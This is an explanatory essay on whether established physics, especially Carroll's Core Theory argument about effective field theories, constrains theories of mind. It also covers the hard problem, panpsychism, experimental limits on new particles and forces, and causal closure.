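# Does known physics constrain theories of mind, and can physics alone settle questions about consciousness?

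## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

A person looks at a red rose and says "I see red." Scientists can explain in outline how this happens. The petals reflect mostly long-wavelength light, the light alters pigment molecules in the eye, nerve cells carry signals to the back of the brain, and after further processing other nerve cells drive the muscles of the larynx and tongue. Many details are missing, but every step consists of matter moving, which is what physics studies. Seeing red also feels a certain way to the person who sees it. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether this physical account explains that feeling too, or ever could, and part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one.

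The first question is whether known physics limits what a theory of mind can claim about the matter in brains. For example, a theory might claim that the decision to speak pushes a few charged atoms through the wall of a nerve cell when they would otherwise have stayed put. This is a claim about charged atoms, and physicists have equations for those. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll says we must either accept what the equations predict for a given brain or modify the physics.

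The second question is whether a complete physical account would settle every question about consciousness. If someone knew the position and motion of every particle in the rose-watcher's body, would anything about the experience of red remain open? In September 2023, Carroll debated the philosopher Philip Goff at Marist University in New York State. According to Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Part of the Fabric of the Universe?*, much of the debate was about whether physical facts alone can account for consciousness, which Carroll affirmed and Goff denied.

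A "yes" to the first question does not imply a "yes" to the second. Even if known physics fixes every movement in the rose-watcher's body, or at least the odds of every movement, down to the breath that carries the words, that premise is only about movement. A conclusion about experience needs a further premise, for instance that having an experience simply consists in matter moving in certain ways. That may well be true, but it needs its own defence.

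The inference also fails in the other direction. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff think that brains use a quantum process missing from current theory, so they would answer "no" to the first question. But Carroll points out that their proposal treats first-person experience the same way as any other purely physical account does.

### What the Core Theory contains

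The Standard Model is the established quantum theory of the known elementary particles and of three forces, which are electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its basic ingredients are fields, which have a value at every point in space. Particles are discrete packets of energy in those fields. In *Electrons Don't Think* (Nautilus, 2020), Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who rejects the idea of conscious particles, counts 25 kinds of particle. These are six quarks, the electron and its five relatives (three of them neutrinos), the photon, eight gluons, two W particles, the Z and the Higgs. Another common count is 17, which treats the gluons as one kind and the two Ws as another. Photons carry electromagnetism, gluons bind quarks into protons and neutrons, and the W and Z carry the weak force, which causes some forms of radioactive decay. The Higgs field gives many of the other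 particles their mass.

Gravity is absent from that list. The physicist Frank Wilczek coined the name "Core Theory" for the Standard Model together with Einstein's general relativity, restricted to places where gravity is weak. In practice, gravity counts as weak everywhere except close to a black hole or something similarly extreme, so the restriction excludes nowhere on Earth. Physicists class the Core Theory as an effective field theory, meaning that it is meant to hold only below a stated energy.

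Very little of this matters in a brain, because most of the heavy particles decay almost at once. Carroll (2021) writes in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that this leaves protons, neutrons, electrons, photons, neutrinos and gravitons (the presumed particles of gravity), and that individual neutrinos and gravitons interact too weakly to make a difference. Protons and neutrons bind into nuclei, of which roughly 254 varieties are stable. Nuclei capture electrons to form atoms, and leftover electrical forces between atoms produce all of chemistry. A nerve impulse is sodium and potassium ions crossing a membrane, and these ions are nuclei and electrons moved by electrical forces. In Carroll's account, quantum electrodynamics, the part of the Core Theory that describes charged particles and electromagnetic fields, covers the physics relevant to human biology apart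 from gravity and nuclear processes. The first question therefore narrows to whether electrons and nuclei inside a head ever do anything that this theory does not allow.

The Core Theory has large gaps. It does not include dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravitational pull, and it does not cover the interiors of black holes or the first moments of the universe. The Standard Model in its original form also gives neutrinos no mass, but experiments have shown that they have a little, and nobody yet knows where it comes from. Carroll concedes all the large gaps and denies that physics is nearly finished. He also calls it ludicrous to suppose that physicists now have the correct theory of higher levels such as psychology or economics. He claims that the missing physics makes no difference to everyday matter. Not every physicist accepts that this claim extends to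 people. Don Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, remarks that there is almost no direct evidence either way on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings.

### Experience and the hard problem

People in this debate often talk past one another because "consciousness" has several meanings. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, distinguishes two. Functional consciousness is a set of abilities, such as thinking, or taking in information about oneself and one's surroundings. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and the dispute over physics is about this second kind. A state is phenomenally conscious when, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like for the creature to be in it, as there is when it feels pain or tastes chocolate.

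The distinction needs care because "red" can describe both the rose and the experience of seeing it. The redness of the petals is a tendency to reflect some wavelengths and absorb others. A physicist can measure it, and it is still there when nobody is looking. The redness in the experience, which philosophers call phenomenal redness, can occur in a dream with no rose in the room.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the "hard problem" its name. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he begins with the problems he calls easy, such as how a brain tells stimuli apart, focuses attention and reports on its own states, though he expects the details to take a century or two to work out. Each asks how a system performs some function, and finding the mechanism answers it. Explaining why the person looking at the rose says "I see red" is an easy problem in this sense. The hard problem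 is why performing all these functions comes with experience. Some philosophers think that no such problem remains once the question is examined closely.

### Supervenience and emergence

One can describe a gas in a sealed box by listing the position and velocity of every molecule, or by giving its temperature. For a simple gas, an exact formula connects the two descriptions. The average energy of the molecules' motion through space is (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

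The temperature *supervenes* on the molecules, which means that the temperature can't differ unless the molecules are doing something different. The reverse doesn't hold, since many different arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. A claim of supervenience doesn't explain why the dependence holds.

The claim has a weaker and a stronger version when applied to minds. In the weaker version, the laws of nature guarantee that two people with exactly the same physical make-up have the same experiences. Many opponents of physicalism accept this but attribute the guarantee to extra laws that link brains to experience. Physicalists need the stronger version, in which no possible world could be physically identical to ours but differ in experience. Philosophers test it by imagining "zombies", which are physically identical to people but have no experiences.

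Emergence is a looser idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, an emergent thing depends on lower-level things but has some autonomy from them. The temperature of a gas is *weakly emergent* because the behaviour it summarises follows from the laws for molecules, even if nobody could do the calculation molecule by molecule. Carroll thinks consciousness is also weakly emergent, and he compared it to a gas in the 2023 debate.

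*Strong emergence* would occur if the gas drifted towards one wall whenever the box held more than a certain number of molecules, even though the laws for molecules, applied to their exact positions and velocities, predicted no drift. Gases don't behave this way, but some philosophers think brains might. If they did, Goff says in *Putting Consciousness First* (2021), a superintelligence that knew everything about the particles in a brain and predicted their next positions from the Core Theory alone would get some of them wrong.

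The term "strong emergence" has two senses, which causes confusion. In Chalmers's *Varieties of Emergence*, a phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Experience could be strongly emergent in this sense while every particle kept exactly to its predicted path, so this deductive sense belongs with the second question. The behavioural sense, in which Goff's superintelligence predicts the particles' paths wrongly, belongs with the first. In *Emergence and Layers of Reality*, a podcast episode on Preposterous Universe, Carroll asks people who invoke emergence to make clear whether they mean that the lower-level laws need changing.

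### The main positions

*Physicalists* hold that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical facts. Most of them think experience plainly affects matter, because it is a brain process and brain processes move the tongue. Surveys suggest that slightly more than half of academic philosophers accept physicalism and about a third reject it, according to Scientific American. Physicalists disagree about what "settle" means in the second question. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, distinguishes those who think the physical facts would, on reflection, explain everything about experience from those who think the physical facts fix experience but nobody could ever deduce it from them.

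The word "physical" is also hard to define, a problem philosophers call Hempel's dilemma, after Carl Hempel. If it means "described by today's physics", physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete and in places inconsistent. But if it means "described by the finished physics of the future", physicalism rules nothing out, since a finished physics might include souls. Mørch adopts a workable solution, defining physicalism as the view that a completed physics, roughly continuous with the present one and without consciousness among its basic ingredients, could fully describe the fundamental constituents of reality. "A complete physical account" in the second question is best read the same way.

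*Dualists* hold that experience is not physical. *Interactionists* are dualists who think experience acts on matter, so they have to say that a purely physical account of the brain leaves out some causes, which experience supplies. *Epiphenomenalists* are dualists who think the brain causes experience but experience has no effect on the brain. Chalmers notes that on this view the sensation of red plays no part in producing the words "I am experiencing red now", which applies directly to the rose example.

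*Panpsychists* hold that experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter, so that even an electron may have an extremely simple form of it. They disagree about whether experience affects how the electron moves. Many rely on *Russellian monism*, named after Bertrand Russell, which is the view that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that matter is in itself experience, or something that gives rise to it. In Goff's *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* (2019), mass is in itself a form of consciousness, which physicists describe only by its behaviour. On this view, experience affects matter, but no prediction in physics has to change, because physicists already measure the effects of experience.

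*Illusionists* hold that the felt qualities people seem to find in experience do not exist and that the brain merely represents them as existing. On this view, there is no extra ingredient whose effect on matter is in question, and the brain's representations cause people to say "I see red" through ordinary physical processes. Illusionists still have to explain why people are so sure that there is a hard problem, a task Chalmers named in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*.

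Epiphenomenalists who accept known physics, and Russellian monists such as Goff, can agree that it constrains theories of mind but deny that physics alone can settle questions about consciousness. Interactionists reject both claims.

### The disputants

Many of the people in this argument contributed to a 2021 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on *Galileo's Error*, Goff's 2019 defence of panpsychism for general readers. Goff edited the issue with the philosopher Alex Moran, and 21 authors responded to the book or its themes. They included the physicists Carroll and Carlo Rovelli, the neuroscientists Anil Seth (against panpsychism) and Christof Koch (sympathetic to it), and the philosophers Keith Frankish, an illusionist, and Galen Strawson, who counts panpsychism as a kind of materialism. Roelofs (2021) argued in *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* that panpsychism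 is not a scientific hypothesis and does not conflict with science. Chalmers and Hossenfelder did not contribute, though Chalmers's hard problem comes up throughout the exchange.

In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, their introduction to the essays, Goff and Moran note that two of the physics papers share the premise that anyone who makes consciousness a fundamental feature of the world must rewrite current physics. Carroll, who wrote one of them, concludes that consciousness is not fundamental. Marina Cortês, Lee Smolin and Clelia Verde, who wrote the other, propose a rewrite. Goff rejects the premise in his reply, *Putting Consciousness First*. He thinks physicists have been studying consciousness all along, under names such as mass and charge.

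## The case that the physics of the brain is already known

If a decision pushed a few sodium ions through the membrane of a nerve cell, either the ions would be violating quantum electrodynamics or something physicists have never detected would be pushing them. Carroll thinks there is good evidence against both, and his 2021 paper on the everyday world sets out the argument in detail. The paper is about what he calls the everyday-life regime, meaning the energies, densities and temperatures that people meet in their normal lives. It hardly mentions brains, but a living brain is well inside that regime.

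The argument has six steps:

1. Whatever laws of physics underlie everyday life, there is good reason to think they take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, and it agrees with all known experimental data in the everyday regime.
3. Within this framework there are only two ways to change the Core Theory: alter how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
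4. Altering the known fields enough to affect everyday life would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments limit such changes too.
5. Experiments also imply that any new field is too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So there is good reason to think that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known.

Carroll means less by "completely known" than the phrase can suggest. His claim is compatible with the gaps he concedes in physics and psychology, with new particles, and with a theory of everything that looks nothing like present physics. He also says that he is offering good reasons and not a proof. Knowing the equations is also different from solving them, and nobody has worked out the behaviour of a single nerve cell from the Core Theory.

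The claim relies on the fact that an effective field theory, unlike older theories, specifies the energies at which it should hold. Newton's law of gravity worked well for more than 150 years before astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly away from its predictions. Nothing in Newton's equation indicated where it would fail. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, but it might just as well have failed where gravity is very weak, at high speeds, or for antimatter. Carroll argues that once physicists have tested an effective field theory across its range of energies, they can trust it even in untested situations within that range, such as the inside of a living head, so long as quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold there.

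### How an effective field theory works

When two electrons repel each other, physicists calculate the odds of each outcome by adding up contributions. In the simplest contribution, one electron passes a photon to the other, and conservation of energy and momentum fixes the photon's momentum. In the next simplest, they exchange two photons, which forms a loop. Some momentum can circulate around this loop without affecting what goes in or comes out, so the calculation has to include every possible value of the circulating momentum, however large. The sum often comes out infinite, which can't be right because the electrons scatter at a finite rate.

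Large momentum means short wavelength, and physicists know least about very short wavelengths. Undiscovered heavy particles could matter there, or space itself might behave differently. In the 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson developed a systematic way to make predictions without this knowledge. One first chooses an energy, called the cutoff and written Λ, above the energies of whatever one wants to predict. One then sorts the ripples in each field into those above the cutoff and those below it. Finally, one adds up the effects of all the ripples above the cutoff, which leaves equations that involve only the ripples below it. Physicists call this last step "integrating out" the high energies.

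Similarly, an engineer calculating how water flows through a pipe needs the water's density and viscosity but not the positions of its molecules, because those two numbers capture everything about the molecules that affects the flow.

The new equations are still local because the ripples that dropped out were too short to link distant places. A field at one point responds only to conditions at that point and right beside it. But the equations now contain infinitely many terms. Moving the cutoff changes the numbers in front of these terms, and the changes cancel out in every prediction about low energies.

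An infinite list of terms sounds useless, and it would be if they all mattered equally. Carroll shows why they don't with an imaginary world that has a single field, φ. The potential energy of the field is

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

where m is the mass of the field's particles and the c's are plain numbers. In the units that particle physicists use, φ is an energy and every term has to be an energy to the fourth power. This is why φ⁶ comes with a division by Λ². In a process at energy E, the φ⁶ term is therefore smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of roughly (E/Λ)², provided that the c's are not far from 1. If E is a billionth of Λ, that factor is 10⁻¹⁸.

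The weak nuclear force is a real example. The W particle, which carries it, has a mass equivalent to about 8 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts. (An electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.) At low energies no W particles are present, and integrating them out leaves a direct interaction among four matter particles, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the W's mass. Enrico Fermi wrote down a theory of this form in the 1930s, decades before anyone detected a W. Neutrinos pass through almost everything because the W's large mass makes this interaction so weak. Fermi's term still has visible effects, because some atomic nuclei decay through it and have no quicker route. But any suppressed term that acts on an ion drifting through a cell membrane has to compete with electrical forces, which do not fade at low energy.

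### The equation

The Core Theory fits on one line, if one is willing to hide a good deal in the symbols. Its central quantity is the action, S:

S = ∫ d⁴x √−g [ R/16πG − ¼F² + iψ̄γDψ + |DΦ|² − V(Φ) + (ψ̄YΦψ + h.c.) + Σ O(Λ) ]

The part before the bracket is an instruction to add up what follows over all of space and time, allowing for curvature. The terms inside do the following:

- R/16πG is gravity. R measures how curved spacetime is, and G is Newton's constant.
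- −¼F² covers the electromagnetic, weak and strong fields, including how light travels.
- iψ̄γDψ describes the matter particles, such as electrons and quarks. The D contains their response to the three forces, so the electrical push on a sodium ion comes from here.
- |DΦ|² − V(Φ) describes the Higgs field, including the energy that keeps it from being zero in empty space.
- ψ̄YΦψ connects matter to the Higgs field and gives particles such as the electron their mass. The letters "h.c." stand for a partner term that the mathematics requires.
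- Σ O(Λ) is the endless list of suppressed terms.

To make a prediction, physicists consider every history that could take the fields from one arrangement to another, including only ripples below the cutoff. Each history contributes the complex number e^(iS), and the squared size of the total gives the probability. In brain tissue, the terms in S for the force fields and the matter particles account for nearly all of what happens.

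Step 1 of the argument needs some reason to think that low-energy physics takes the form of a quantum field theory. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that it must look like one if four assumptions are true: quantum mechanics holds; the laws obey special relativity, so they are the same for all observers in steady motion; experiments far apart do not influence each other's results (cluster decomposition); and at low energies the world contains things that behave like particles. The conclusion would follow whether the deepest level consists of strings, grains of space or something nobody has imagined, which is how Carroll can reach conclusions about kettles and brains without a theory of everything. Weinberg called the result a "folk theorem" because nobody has rigorously proved it.

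### The energies in a brain

With the cutoff in place, checking whether the Core Theory applies to brains is mostly arithmetic. Carroll sets the tested range at 10¹¹ eV per particle. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, smashes protons together at a total energy of about 10¹³ eV, but the quarks and gluons inside each proton share that energy, so 10¹¹ eV is a sensible figure for individual collisions. The table compares this limit with some everyday energies. The three figures for living tissue are textbook values, and the rest are Carroll's.

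| Process | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Random motion of a molecule at body temperature | 0.04 |
| Sodium or potassium ion crossing the voltage of a resting nerve membrane | 0.07 |
| Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel | about 0.5 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
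| Fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Upper end of the everyday regime | 10⁹ |
| Tested range of the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

Carroll extends the everyday regime up to 10⁹ eV so that it covers nuclear reactions, such as those that make sunlight, with some margin. Nuclear decay also happens in the brain, because a small fraction of the potassium in nerve cells is radioactive. Each decay releases about a million electronvolts, which is far more than a chemical reaction releases but a thousand times less than Carroll's upper limit. The chemistry of thinking stays below 10² eV by any reasonable estimate. That leaves a gap of nine powers of ten between the processes that move ions and the energies at which the theory might begin to fail.

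All these figures are energies per particle. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or more than 10²⁰ eV every second, which is a billion times the tested limit, but its cells use that energy half an electronvolt at a time. The hidden physics above the cutoff matters only when individual particles collide with enough energy to disturb it, and the energies of separate particles do not add together to reach that threshold.

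### Why a new particle would have shown up

An unknown particle, X, might affect electrons in the brain even if the known fields behave as expected. To do so, X would have to interact with electrons through a carrier, Y. Carroll then uses a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. The formula for an X bouncing off an electron also describes, with different values put in, an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, meeting and turning into a Y, which then becomes an X and an anti-X. On a diagram of the collision, the change amounts to a quarter turn. So if X can push electrons around, electrons and positrons can create X by colliding with enough energy.

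The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000, collided electrons with positrons and produced Z particles in great numbers. A Z can decay into anything that interacts with it and is light enough, including neutrinos, which escape undetected. If the Z could also decay into unknown particles that escape detection, its lifetime would be shorter and a smaller share of its decays would be visible. Physicists express the invisible share as a number of neutrino types. The Core Theory has three, and Carroll quotes the LEP result as 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

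That number is now out of date. It was nearly two standard deviations below three, a mild discrepancy that lasted twenty years. The count depends on knowing how many collisions took place, which the experimenters estimated from how often electrons and positrons glanced off each other at small angles. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, recalculated the expected rate of these glancing collisions and found it about 0.05% lower than the LEP teams had assumed. Physicists had also recently discovered that effects within the beams had thrown the estimate off by almost 0.1%. The corrected number is 2.9963 ± 0.0074, in good agreement with three. It leaves slightly more room above three than the old number did, but only about a hundredth of a neutrino type, which doesn't help the case for a particle that moves ions.

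Carroll takes the LEP count to exclude every unknown particle that is lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV and interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. The count alone doesn't quite establish this, because it covers only what the Z decays into, and a particle might interact with electrons through some new carrier while barely interacting with the Z. By crossing symmetry, collisions would still produce such a particle. Experimenters look for collisions in which they detect a single photon and the rest of the energy is missing. The exclusion therefore rests on several kinds of search.

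A particle that took part in thought would have to interact with atoms in the body far more often than neutrinos do. About 10 trillion neutrinos cross each square centimetre of a person every second, and Carroll estimates that roughly one will interact with an atom in that person's body in a lifetime.

An undiscovered particle could instead be too heavy for accelerators to make. If it is stable, its total mass cannot exceed the mass of dark matter that astronomers infer. For a particle of 10¹¹ eV, this allows about three per litre in our part of the galaxy. A human brain has a volume of a little over a litre, so it would hold at most about four of them at a time, among some 10²⁶ atoms.

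### Why a new force would be too weak

A field can also have noticeable effects even if its individual particles are never detected. Nobody has detected an individual graviton, but the combined gravity of all the matter in the Earth is easy to feel. A fifth force could work the same way, perhaps between neurons. Its range would depend on the mass of the particle that carries it, with lighter particles giving longer ranges. Carroll concentrates on ranges above a micrometre, since an average human cell is between 10 and 100 micrometres across.

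Experimenters describe such a force by adding a piece to Newton's formula for gravitational energy:

V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + αe^(−r/λ))

Here α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity, and λ is its range. At distances much greater than λ, the extra term becomes negligible.

Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020), in *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, hung a thin platinum disc from a fibre, close to a rotating disc. Both discs had patterns of holes, so the gravity of the rotating disc twisted the hanging one back and forth in a predictable rhythm. The team brought the discs to within 52 micrometres of each other, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper, and Newton's law fitted the twisting very well. They concluded with 95% confidence that any new force as strong as gravity has a range below 38.6 micrometres. This limit is tighter than the 100 micrometres that Carroll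 took from an older survey. Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki (2026), in *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law*, still count this experiment among the best at ranges between a micrometre and a millimetre. They report that a new force with a range of centimetres can be at most a ten-thousandth as strong as gravity.

Gravity is negligible even between whole cells. Two nerve-cell bodies, each 10 micrometres across with their centres 20 micrometres apart, attract each other with a force of about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ newtons. A single motor protein hauling cargo inside a cell pulls about 10¹⁴ times harder.

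The limits are looser at shorter ranges. Carroll allows a force 10⁹ times as strong as gravity at one micrometre, but this would still have only about 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of the electrical force between two protons. If such a force acted between the two nerve cells in the example, the motor protein would still pull about 100,000 times harder. Even that comparison overstates the force's effect, because its range is so short that it would barely reach from one cell to the other.

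The limits are looser there because ordinary forces between small objects swamp any tiny new force. These include forces from stray electric charge and the Casimir force, an attraction between very close surfaces that arises from quantum fluctuations in empty space. Chen, Tham and colleagues (2014), in *Stronger limits on hypothetical Yukawa interactions in the 30-8000 nm range*, found a way to cancel most of the Casimir force. They made a disc with alternating sectors of gold and silicon, covered it with a smooth layer of gold, and rotated it beneath a gold-coated sphere. The Casimir force depends mainly on the surface, which was gold everywhere. A new force that reached deeper would have been stronger over the gold sectors, since gold is much denser than silicon, so the pull on the sphere would have pulsed as the disc turned. The team found no pulse, and this tightened the earlier limits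 by up to a factor of a thousand. A cell has none of these precautions and is full of charged molecules in salty water, so the electrical forces that complicate these experiments also drown out any new force in living tissue.

Neutron stars now give some of the tightest limits on new forces. If a light particle carried a new force between protons and neutrons, the interior of a neutron star would emit those particles, and the star would cool faster. *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated cooling with the ages and brightness of five old neutron stars and found no sign of the extra energy loss. Its best limit on the strength of such a force is about 4 × 10¹⁰ times gravity, or about 10⁻²⁶ of electromagnetism. Its limits improve on earlier ones at ranges from about a micrometre down to a picometre,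 roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom. Uncertainty in the nuclear physics could change the limit on the coupling by a factor of two or three, but this hardly matters when the limit is so far below the strength of electromagnetism.

The result applies to a force that acts equally on protons and neutrons. A force between electrons and nuclei would be more relevant to chemistry, and the laboratory limits on it are much weaker. Murata and colleagues use recent measurements of how an atom's light shifts between isotopes to limit such a force to about 10²⁹ times the strength of gravity. That is still less than a ten-billionth of the electrical attraction between an electron and a proton.

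### What the muon results add

For about twenty years, one of the most prominent hints of a problem with the Standard Model involved the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. A muon acts like a tiny magnet, and physicists express its strength as a number, g. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2. Quantum fluctuations involving other particles push it slightly higher, and undiscovered particles would also contribute. If the measured excess differed from the calculated one, the Standard Model would be missing at least one particle.

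In the early 2000s, a measurement of the muon's magnetic moment at Brookhaven National Laboratory disagreed with the standard prediction by more than three standard deviations. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result of a successor experiment at Fermilab, which agreed with Brookhaven's and was more than four times as precise. The prediction, however, has changed. The hardest part to calculate is the effect of quarks and gluons, which theorists used to infer from data on electron-positron collisions. In 2025 the international group that maintains the prediction replaced those data with lattice calculations, which simulate the strong force on a grid of points. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), this raised the calculated effect from 6931 to 7132, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The measured value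 and the new prediction now differ by only 0.6 standard deviations.

Theory and experiment now agree on the muon magnetic moment partly because the prediction has become less precise, and theorists still have some disagreements about it. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026), which combines lattice results with some collision data, gives a value within 0.5 standard deviations of experiment. *Muon and Tau Anomalies* (2026), a review that relies on collision data, still finds a gap of about two standard deviations. Jegerlehner (2026), in *Lepton Magnetic Moments*, argues that the collision data need a correction that would largely remove the conflict, and considers the Standard Model better supported than ever.

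This supports step 2 of the argument only a little, because muons play no part in how nerve cells work and the dispute concerned only about two parts in a million of a small correction. Had the gap survived, it would have mattered to particle physicists but changed nothing about sodium ions. Aguillard and colleagues note that the muon is about 40,000 times as sensitive as the electron to many kinds of new physics. This factor is roughly the square of the ratio of their masses, and the electron's lower sensitivity reflects the same kind of suppression that makes the φ⁶ term small. Heavy unknown particles that barely show up in the muon would therefore affect the electrons in a brain far less.

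### How well the premises hold

Step 1 depends on Weinberg's folk theorem, which is probably the least secure part of the argument. The supporting calculations assume that fields stay close to their values in empty space, so they do not cover black holes, but this matters little for brains. The four assumptions are a greater concern, because physicists have tested quantum mechanics and relativity with extraordinary precision, but mostly on particles, atoms and fairly simple lumps of matter. As Page remarks, there is almost no direct evidence about conscious beings. But people consist of the same atoms as everything else, and chemists have never needed different rules for the atoms in living things. This is a strong reason to apply the theory to brains, though doing so still means extrapolating from simpler systems.

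Step 4 relies on what physicists call naturalness, the expectation that the c's are not far from 1. This expectation has a mixed record. Similar reasoning predicts that the energy of empty space should be vastly greater than it is, and it led many physicists to expect new particles that would explain the Higgs particle's low mass, but none has been found. Carroll's argument can rely mostly on experiment instead. For a φ⁶ term to rival the ordinary terms at 10² eV, its c would have to be about 10¹⁸. But the term's effect relative to the ordinary terms grows with the square of the energy, so at 10¹⁰ eV it would be 10¹⁶ times larger, and accelerator experiments would have detected it. The same reasoning does not cover an effect that appears only when a great many particles are arranged in a special way, as some philosophers suspect happens in brains.

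The philosopher of physics Emily Adlam raises a more unusual challenge. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), she doubts that quantum field theory requires what happens at large scales to be fixed by what happens at small ones. The numbers in the theory's equations change with the scale of description, and physicists usually picture that change as running from small scales to large ones. Adlam argues that the mathematics works equally well in both directions, except at special values where the numbers stop changing. If so, what happens at small scales might sometimes depend on what happens at large ones, and there might be no complete description of the smallest scales on which everything else depends. Other philosophers dispute this reversibility. Sébastien Rivat, whom Adlam cites, holds that integrating out high energies, the method Carroll uses, permanently discards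 information. Adlam presents her case as a reason to stop taking the usual picture for granted, not as a refutation of it.

Even if Adlam is right, her argument gives very little support to believers in a non-physical mind. She says she is arguing against reduction by size, the idea that large things reduce to smaller ones. Large physical things might fail to supervene on small physical things while everything, including minds, still supervened on the physical world as a whole. Carroll might have to reconsider the word "supervenes" in his title, but the Core Theory's predictions for an ion at a tenth of an electronvolt would stay the same.

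Carroll also openly assumes that the world is entirely physical, and this premise matters most for the argument about minds. His case therefore cannot independently prove physicalism, and an interactionist can reject it at the start. But the interactionist still has to explain why an influence strong enough to move ions has never disturbed measurements made with an accelerator or a torsion balance. Carroll lists three ways his conclusion could still be false: forces might depend on how a whole system is arranged, the outcomes of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern, or the world might not be entirely physical.

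## From known physics to a rule about explaining the brain

If the Core Theory is right about every electron and nucleus in a brain, that seems to support the rule that an explanation of a brain process may invoke only properties of matter that established physics contains, such as mass, charge and spin. Carroll comes close to this rule when he writes that physicists would have to overturn much of quantum field theory to make room for any new influence relevant to consciousness.

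The argument for the rule runs as follows:

1. A brain consists of known particles, mainly electrons and nuclei, and the fields through which they interact.
2. Known laws fix what these particles do, or at least the odds of each thing they might do.
3. A property that makes a difference to what the particles do must therefore appear in those laws.
4. So an explanation of a brain process may not invoke any other property.

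Chemistry supports the claim about what brains are made of, and the evidence for the Core Theory supports the claim about laws, but the phrase "makes a difference" is a problem.

### Why someone takes a hand off a stove

Read strictly, the rule requires people to explain brain processes in terms of particles, without mentioning nerve cells or pains. A more permissive reading allows explanations in terms of nerve cells, beliefs and pains, provided that these are higher-level descriptions of something the physics already determines.

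Suppose someone rests a hand on a stove that is slowly heating up, and takes it away when it starts to hurt. (If the stove were already very hot, a spinal reflex would pull the hand back before the person felt anything, so pain would not explain the first movement.) An explanation in particle terms would list the state of every electron and nucleus in the person and the stove, then use the Core Theory to show that the atoms of the hand end up 20 centimetres away. Nobody can do this calculation. Even if someone could, the result would cover only that one arrangement of particles, so it would not show that the hand would also have moved if a few thousand ions had started somewhere else.

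Suppose someone touches a hot pan and pulls their hand away. A physiologist would say that heat opened channels in the nerve endings of the skin, ions flowed in and set off impulses, and the brain eventually sent impulses to the muscles of the arm. This explains why the person would not have pulled away under a local anaesthetic, which blocks some of the channels involved. A friend would say that it hurt and the person wanted it to stop. This explanation is also useful, because it suggests that the same person might hold on longer to a hot dish containing the family's dinner.

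The Core Theory's equation contains no term for channels, pain or temperature. Yet the stove's temperature makes a difference, because the hand would have stayed put on a cold stove. So a property can make a difference, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, without appearing in the basic laws.

The premise is true in a narrower sense, in which a property makes a difference only if changing it, while leaving every particle and field exactly as it was, would change what happens next. Temperature makes no difference in this sense, because it cannot change while the molecules stay the same. The argument then rules out only a pain that could vary independently of the physics and send sodium ions through a membrane when the Core Theory predicted that they would stay. It does not rule out explaining the hand's movement by pain, just as it does not rule out explaining the burn by heat, so it supports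 only the permissive reading.

Carroll himself accepts that conscious states are real and play causal roles. He says that someone who hears that a woman is conscious of being watched can predict fairly reliably what she will do.

The permissive reading requires the physics to determine the pain, but the argument doesn't show that the physics does so without the extra laws that many dualists believe in.

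### Forms of causal closure

Philosophers usually discuss these matters in terms of causes. The physical world is "causally closed" if the search for the causes of a physical event never has to leave the physical world. This idea comes in several strengths:

- In a weak form, which comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, a physical event that has a cause at a certain time has a physical cause at that time.
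- In the standard form, every physical event that has a cause has a *sufficient* physical cause, one that is enough to bring the event about.
- In a strong form, physical events have only physical causes.

The weak form allows a non-physical pain and a brain state to move the hand together when neither could have done so alone. The standard form rules this out but still allows the pain to be a second, redundant cause. The strong form rules out every non-physical cause, which comes close to simply denying what interactionists believe, so it is hard to use against dualists. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argued that this difficulty is general, and that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to find a closure principle strong enough to refute dualism but modest enough for evidence to support it.

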